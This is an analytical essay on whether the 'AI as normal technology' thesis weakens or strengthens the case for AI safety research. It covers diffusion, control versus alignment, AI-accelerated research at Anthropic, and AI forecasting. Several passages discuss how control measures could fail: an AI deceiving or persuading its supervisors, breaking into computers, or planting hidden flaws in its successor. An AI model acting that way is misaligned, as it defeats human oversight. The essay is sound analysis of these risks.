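# Does the view of AI as normal technology weaken or strengthen the case for AI safety research and existential-risk concern?

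## What the normal-technology view claims, and how it bears on safety

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the view of artificial intelligence as a normal technology in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They hold that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies have, and that people can keep it under control throughout. The essay argues against what they call the superintelligence view, which holds that AI may soon far exceed people in ability and escape their control.

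The dispute bears directly on AI safety, the field of research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many also work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, because they expect AI systems to become too capable for anyone to restrain from outside. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that expectation is mistaken, and the field's work at first seems much less urgent.

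The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published two weeks before the essay. Kokotajlo later debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast. According to the podcast's summary of his case, he argues that an intelligence explosion is close, in which AI systems improve AI systems until their abilities far exceed human ones.

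### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI a normal technology. They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and say people should treat it as one, keeping control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

The prescription matters more than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own course, so part of their forecast depends on people choosing well. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan argued that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian, even if those systems were aligned. He thinks society can avoid that future, but only through hard political work, and he offers no guarantee. Narayanan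 and Kapoor's essay is therefore not a promise that things will turn out safely.

The word "normal" has itself drawn criticism. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and questions how that could be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They write that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, if it had made the contrast with the superintelligence view clear enough. They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

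In the guide's shorter statement of the thesis, a long causal chain links an increase in AI capability to its effect on society. Developing AI is only the first step, and its benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many chances to step in and can worry less about how fast capabilities improve. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

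Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and its first sentence nearly is one. Few people would deny that an unused model harms nobody. The inference that deployment leaves others enough time and visible warning to step in is contestable, because a laboratory that sets a model to work on its own research has deployed it well before any customer sees it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects *even if* capabilities advance quickly. When some readers warmed to the essay after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a startling new model does not refute the view. Scores on capability tests are therefore poor evidence for or against it, and it should be judged by how people adopt and control AI after capabilities advance.

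### Why a capable technology can take decades to matter

For the economic half of their argument Narayanan and Kapoor adapt diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new technologies spread. They use four terms:

- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* is the making of products and applications with those methods.
- *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
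- *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms, laws and habits to change.

Their main historical example is the electric factory. The economic historian Paul David (1990) dates Edison's first central generating stations, in New York and London, to 1881. In 1900 electric motors still drove only a small part of the machinery in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) reports that American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than one percent a year for some thirty years, then by more than five percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Clear productivity gains therefore appeared in the statistics about 40 years after the first power stations.

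The delay came mostly from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts running through the whole plant. Owners who took up electricity tended to keep this arrangement and replace the steam engine with electric motors, each turning a length of shafting for a group of machines. This saved little, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked. Many gave each machine its own motor only when they built new factories in the 1920s. Most of the benefit came from the rearrangement this allowed. Without the heavy shafts, the building could be a light single storey, the machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, and one department could change its equipment without stopping the rest.

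The history is good evidence that a lag can be long, but weaker evidence about how long the next one will be. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge partly to regional utilities, which had cut the price of power, and to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had left industrial wages 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. With different politics, the surge could have come at another time. The gains also came quickly once they began, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the same decade. A society that prepares for gradual change over 40 years might find that most of it happens in the last ten.

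In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits AI's path into four stages. For each stage, he gives an example from software, a way to measure it and a reason for delay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
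| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

Adaptation is the stage that took 40 years in the factories. In his keynote, Narayanan judged that it had not really begun for AI, even in software engineering, where workers took up AI agents early. Figures in the 2025 essay support this, though they are now old. In August 2024, some 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still found average economic growth and unemployment below five percent.

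Narayanan and Kapoor add that fear of accidents slows adoption most where the stakes are highest. Their example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but badly in hospitals, where it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that somebody had already spotted the problem. The example shows why careful institutions hold back. But many hospitals had installed the tool before outside researchers found the fault, so it is weak support for the claim that caution comes before adoption.

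### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about safety by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, an AI model that understands banking software perfectly has a capability, and it gains power when somebody gives it the credentials to move money.

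Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the feared disaster in two steps. Rising capability leads to AI systems with more and more power, and that power leads to people losing control. Since they do not expect capabilities to stop rising, they think the disaster could be prevented at either step.

People who hold the superintelligence view think that a sufficiently capable AI system will gain power one way or another, so they focus on alignment, which would stop a powerful system from using that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on to do this, and hope instead to keep AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

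"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "control" broadly, to include audits before a system is deployed, monitoring while it runs, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. The paper also borrows the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. It recommends that designers make an agent's actions reversible where possible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. It argues against having a person approve every step, because either the person would end up approving steps without checking them or the system would lose out to a less careful competitor.

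In the guide they write that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They are highly confident of this partly because they believe AI systems will not be much more capable than people who have AI tools of their own, so supervisors will never be hopelessly outclassed. They are also confident because they believe firms test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and that a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running.

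The main question is whether an AI system can gain power that people didn't give it. If it can't, careful people can limit its power, and ordinary engineering and management tools can do much to keep it safe. If a capable system can gain power by deceiving its supervisors or breaking into other computers, capability and power are much harder to separate, and least privilege is only as effective as the software that enforces it.

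### Two arguments that can come apart

The claim that AI will diffuse slowly and the claim that it can be controlled rest on different evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that the economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one set while rejecting or doubting the other.

Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs and the wider economy but remained far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they grant that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They say their case on misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on how well society can withstand attacks, and employment statistics are not evidence about either.

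The economic and safety arguments are not completely separate. Both assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. The safety argument also relies a little on the economic claim that AI will diffuse slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation would be harder if adoption moved so fast that regulators could act only when it was too late, so a reader who rejects the claim of slow diffusion should trust control somewhat less.

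They also warn against looking for a middle position between their view and *AI 2027*. They argue that the two rest on such different accounts of cause and effect that a mixture risks being incoherent, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. This is hard to reconcile with their saying that readers may accept half of the view. They probably object to blending rival accounts of a single mechanism, but not to holding different opinions about two mechanisms. The remark about wholesale error still matters for safety, because it suggests that their view may need a large correction if events begin to go against it. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves.

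### Five kinds of risk and five verdicts

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort the dangers of AI by how each arises. They leave out military AI because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment.

- **Accidents.** Developers and the firms that deploy AI should prevent them; market pressure will often suffice, and regulation should fill the gaps.
- **Arms races**, in which competitors deploy AI with too little oversight. These are an old problem that differs from industry to industry, and regulators can handle them industry by industry.
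- **Misuse.** The danger is real, but a model usually cannot tell a marketing email from a fraudulent one, so the main defences belong further downstream, in email filters, secure software and the screening of dangerous materials.
- **Misalignment.** Catastrophe from this source is by far the most speculative of the five, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Deception by AI systems is an engineering problem, though an important one.
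- **Systemic harm**, such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of democracy. If AI is normal, these matter far more than the catastrophic risks, though they are unlikely to be existential.

On readiness for catastrophic risks as a whole, Narayanan's slides carry a one-line answer: "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to dismissing a danger only with misalignment, and even there they call for research. For misuse and accidents, they mostly argue for putting the defences in a different place. That is a disagreement about methods, and it gives little indication of how much safety work the world needs.

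### Four questions inside the case for safety research

The case for AI safety research involves at least four questions: how large the risk is, how soon work on it is needed, which research is worth doing, and which policies the risk justifies. People often argue about these as if they were one question, but someone who adopts the normal-technology view will revise the answers in different directions.

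Someone who comes to accept the normal-technology view will think a hostile takeover by AI less likely than before. How much less likely is hard to say, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. A median forecast gives little information about extreme outcomes. A person could share theirs and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in ten, and most of the argument about existential risk is over that difference. The same person should also worry more than before about inequality and concentrated power.

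The view also has mixed implications for when safety work should be done. If large effects take decades, work on the most advanced systems can seem premature, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that trying to see past the world they describe would be like trying to predict electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell concludes that anything done today against superintelligence will prove mistargeted, but adds that this is no argument against laws on present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor treat some other work as urgent. They observe that regulation lags behind technology even at today's speed, and their 2026 reply to Thompson calls for steps against biological attacks, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to begin now.

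The view most clearly adds to the case for safety research through the work it recommends, much of which safety researchers already do. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more funding to study AI risks. They complain that existing work concentrates on what models could do, while hardly anyone knows how criminals and other attackers actually use them. They credit technical safety researchers with many useful ideas, including AI systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person. They also want designs less prone to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it.

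"AI as Normal Technology" also supports such research in a way that it does not press. Since it does not count on alignment to prevent a disaster, much of the protection has to come from control and from defences outside the AI system, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. Narayanan's own measurements suggest that control still needs work. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability, which includes consistency and whether a failure is recoverable, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He presents this as a reason why firms are slow to automate, but it is just as good a reason to fund research on how AI agents fail.

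A mistake would do the most harm in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Much of what they recommend, including transparency rules for developers, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help on either view of the future. But they also want to encourage competition and the open release of models, and they acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever arrived. They advise pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Following that advice requires a way to notice in time that AI has stopped behaving like a normal technology, and developing one is a task for safety research.

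## Whether slow adoption buys time when laboratories automate their own research

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades to spread. If they are right, society should have years to observe and respond to the effects of even a startling discovery. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they extend this reasoning to arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods.

The argument that slow adoption buys time assumes that the adopters who matter are spread across society. But AI companies also use AI for their own research. If that speeds up the research, better models arrive sooner and do more of the next round of research, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement. It doesn't require hospitals, banks or schools to adopt AI.

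### The adopters who set the pace

Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project raised this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and think the resulting models would make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about what AI can't do irrelevant.

Alexander first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users. Even the boldest hospital is fairly careful, and it has to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its systems and train its staff before using it. A doctor can consult a chatbot without any of those steps. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He concludes that the most aggressive adopters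 will set the pace of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures are a poor measure of diffusion, which depends on how long people use AI and what they use it for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than one percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. This is a good reply for the ordinary professions. The figures are now old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

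Alexander's second complaint doesn't depend on how many people use AI. In the scenario he and his colleagues describe, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Their evidence on the last two is thin. They cite a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but those employees may mostly have been drafting emails. They also cite $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, but contracts are weak evidence of how soldiers use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so their forecast is no reason to worry less about it.

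The case for expecting fast adoption is much stronger for the laboratories. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they don't need outside approval to start using a new model themselves.

### Two speeds of adoption

About 18 percent of American firms surveyed by the US Census Bureau said in November 2025 that they used AI, and 22 percent said so in July 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". That share rose from under one percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

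| | American firms | Research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of firms that use AI | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" |
| Earlier figure | About 18% (November 2025) | Under 1% (February 2026) |
| Later figure | 22% (July 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Who supplies the answer | The firms themselves | A Claude model, working from company records |

Anthropic's measure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

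According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouping them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The index therefore depends on records Anthropic chose and ratings produced by its own model. Anthropic acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that laboratories have no standard method for this and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

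The jump to 26 percent probably also exaggerates the underlying change. A task counts toward the figure only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them to it together.

The Census figure has the opposite weakness, because a yes-or-no question counts a firm as a user even if one clerk occasionally drafts a letter with AI. The two figures measure different things, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. But the Census figure rose by four percentage points in eight months, while the other figure, which is based on a much more demanding test, rose by about 25 points in six. This is roughly what we would expect from Alexander's argument. We can infer little from slow diffusion through the economy about how fast a laboratory will adopt its own product.

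### Whether the research has sped up

A company can hand much of its work to AI without getting results any sooner. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for pace, which the company reaches when AI lets it make two years of research progress in one.

For most of 2026, the evidence suggested that AI had not sharply accelerated AI research. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model had been a striking advance, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large amount of training compute might have explained it. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold for such an acceleration. In September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. That month Ramez Naam, a technology writer, interpreted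 OpenAI's chart of its models' results on real research tasks as flat.

The case against a runaway loop was reasonable then but is weaker now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

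METR examined how the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, changed over time on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, which was Todd's alternative explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

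The doubling is far from certain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) noted that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are added. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reported METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

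Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company was about to sell shares to the public and had a commercial interest in appearing to progress quickly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

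Anthropic then changed its assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had released Mythos 5.2 and said that this model alone probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the filing was about where the company expects its research to go.

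Doubling the pace of research once would not create a runaway loop. Suppose each new generation of models used to take 12 months. If AI doubles the pace only once, each later generation takes six months, and progress is fast but steady. If each generation instead halves the time needed for the next, they take 12 months, then six, then three, and any number of them would fit into two years. Training runs take time, so the halving would have to stop at some point, but AI could advance a great deal before then.

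One change of slope in a year of data can't distinguish these patterns. The important question is whether the speed-up keeps growing. METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time, and it saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of those obstacles changed several times during the review, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion.

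None of this requires full automation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed two readings of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers saw the beginnings of full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's findings partly fit both readings, since Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, yet the pace appears to have doubled. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

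### Whether the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor give two kinds of reason to doubt that faster research will transform the world quickly. The first concerns the research itself. The number of papers on AI has been doubling in less than two years, but they point out that more papers don't necessarily mean more new ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

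Alexander accepts the last point. His model contains no sudden jump either, and he compares its curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Calling progress "gradual" therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how steep the curve is.

The second reason is that AI often has to learn from the outside world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, was better than any human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because developers had to make each round safe before they could put more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important uses of AI to develop the way self-driving cars did.

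Alexander answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He thinks the delay came from the large amount of data that AI needs, and that AI may come to need less. He is right that no known law fixes that amount. But a teenager starts with years of experience of the physical world, and some experiments, such as a five-year drug trial, take a long time however quickly the experimenter learns.

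AI research looks more like chess than like driving, because its experiments run on computers, failures waste money rather than endanger people, and researchers can score many of the results within hours or days. Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction between these two kinds of task therefore suggests that AI research is one of the activities that AI could speed up most.

Their main reply, given in the guide, is that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because it can't remove the bottlenecks outside the system.

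Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how such bottlenecks work. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Even if AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before.

Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. In informal polls, employees with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the exact ratio means little, but both numbers are consistent with the formula. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, all the work together would go about twice as fast. Anthropic's essay *When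 AI builds itself* names human review of code as one bottleneck now slowing the work, according to The Decoder.

That example also shows where the reply is weak. Unlike a shortage of chips or electricity, human review limits a company only as long as its managers insist on it, and a company that fears losing to a rival can decide to review less. Safety researchers worry about that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. For limits like human review, "should be" is the more important part, because they last only if somebody defends them.

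The reply is more convincing about effects on the wider economy. A model that is brilliant at AI research would still have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and court decisions. Alexander thinks a superintelligent system could get around some of these obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. That would require AI to be much more persuasive than people are, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will be.

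Their position on self-improvement is also less settled than it first seems. They say it isn't a crux for them, but they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. If outside bottlenecks were certain to hold, self-improvement wouldn't make their thesis any less likely. They presumably mean that they trust the bottlenecks but could be mistaken about them, which is sensible. But that makes progress in AI research important evidence about their view, even though they say that advances in capability generally are not.

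In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where AI builds its own successor without human help, still has not happened. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI might be capable of it in the near future, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a newsletter that regards such warnings as marketing. Even someone who heavily discounts Amodei's forecast should think the condition in that footnote more likely to come true than it seemed when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it.

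### How much time this leaves for safety work

Slow diffusion buys time against harms that depend on widespread use. AI has to be widely adopted before it can displace whole professions or leave courts and hospitals dependent on systems that nobody understands. In the meantime, researchers can study the early adopters, and governments can correct mistakes before most people are exposed to them.

Slow adoption gives almost no extra time to prepare for harms that can begin inside a laboratory. A thief could steal a powerful model before the company sells it. An AI system that does research could introduce hidden flaws into its successor. A company could also build up capabilities without the public's knowledge, a danger that both sides warned about in a joint statement in 2025. Precautions against these harms have to be ready when staff first use the model, which may be months before its release.

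Anthropic's own threshold for automated R&D shows how short the notice can be. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have specific protections in place by the time it reached the threshold, including stronger defences against theft and monitoring of all activity in its AI development. In August it thought it had not reached the threshold, but by 10 November it had decided that it had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The company therefore had at most three months' notice, and legislatures rarely pass a law that quickly.

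Slow diffusion may even reduce the warning outsiders get, because when few people use the most advanced systems, few discover what they can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system. If it can test only released models, it will probably miss this kind of acceleration, so outside evaluators will need regular access to the models laboratories use internally.

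Faster research also makes a decade of delay less helpful. If AI improves at twice its former pace, ten years of slow adoption will bring as much progress as twenty years did at the old rate. Institutions that adapt no faster than before will then have to deal with much more capable systems, even if automated research never leads to runaway progress.

Safety research could keep up with capabilities research if AI sped up both equally, but there is some reason to doubt that it will. During one week in July, Anthropic devoted about six percent of its AI research compute to safety. The company called this a conservative estimate and noted that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise. That is a fair defence, but it also means that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model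 by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment. If AI speeds them up unequally, the safety work that depends most on human judgement will need to start earliest, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

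## The predictions that AI will not greatly outperform people at persuasion and forecasting

The danger of faster AI research depends on the abilities it produces. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even very advanced AI will have little advantage over people in most important work, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay names two areas where events could prove them wrong. They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. For forecasting, they were mainly comparing AI with teams of trained people, especially teams that use simple automated tools.

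"AI as Normal Technology" uses both predictions to support the view that AI will not hopelessly outclass supervisors who have AI tools of their own. If that is right, it argues, control becomes "much more tractable", especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded worry. Suppose an AI agent needs a manager's permission to move money. That requirement gives no protection if the agent can predict exactly what the manager will check, or can talk her into approving a transfer she should refuse.

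### Why there might be a ceiling near human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a limit on forecasting accuracy because of what they call irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from the randomness of events and that no skill can remove. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a probability *p* of winning. A forecaster who says *q* can expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and only the first term depends on skill. If *p* is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21 and one who says 60 percent can expect 0.22, so even a far more capable AI system could improve on the second forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

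Nothing in chess is random or hidden, so extra calculation keeps finding better moves, and a person paired with a chess program can do little better than play the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. When part of a task requires superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for that part and stay in charge of the rest.

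Scott Alexander agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. In the AI Futures Project response, he and his colleagues describe how new methods keep overtaking the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasting in the 1980s, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus found ways to combine many people's predictions that beat any single person. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Alexander compares placing the limit at the human level to timing the fastest human runner and concluding that 25 miles per hour must be the speed of light. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, and more plausibly near its limit than most things.

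Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this history supports them. They count people's tools as part of human ability, so they never meant that biology fixes it. They also think irreducible error can change, since better polls make elections easier to predict. They claim that forecasting needs fairly little computation, so trained teams with simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy that the data allow.

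That reply is right about biology but doesn't account for how much a forecaster can read. The floor *p*(1 − *p*) depends on what the forecaster knows, and an AI system can read far more than a person before a deadline. Reading speed therefore helps in forecasting, though calculation speed may not help as it does in chess. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster thinks a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour.

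### Whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence is an incoherent concept because intelligence is not well defined across species or measurable on a single scale. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They add that modern humans would count as superintelligent compared with people without technology.

Alexander and his colleagues answer with a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others, which uses similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define. A 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a man by some measures and smaller by others, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger. In the same way, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

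Alexander's argument is stronger, because a blurred boundary doesn't make large differences meaningless. The comparison with people who use AI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a person with an AI system can always copy its answer and so need never do worse than the system alone. That would be true even if the system were far more capable than the person, who would then be supervising it in name only. Control depends on whether people can tell when the system is wrong, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

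For the same reason, a fair test of the forecasting prediction has to limit the human team to simple tools, as the original wording suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant did raise forecasting accuracy, by 24 to 28 percent. But a team that could consult the best AI forecaster would be very unlikely to lose to it.

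### Forecasting contests

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the evidence favoured it. Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four successive quarters, ending in June 2025. The professionals won every time, although one of the margins was small enough that it could have been due to chance. On a scale where zero means equal skill, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20, with the lowest score in the last quarter. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put its professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

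The gap then narrowed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Across all questions, the superforecasters kept a small lead over Cassi's system, but chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 41 percent of the time.

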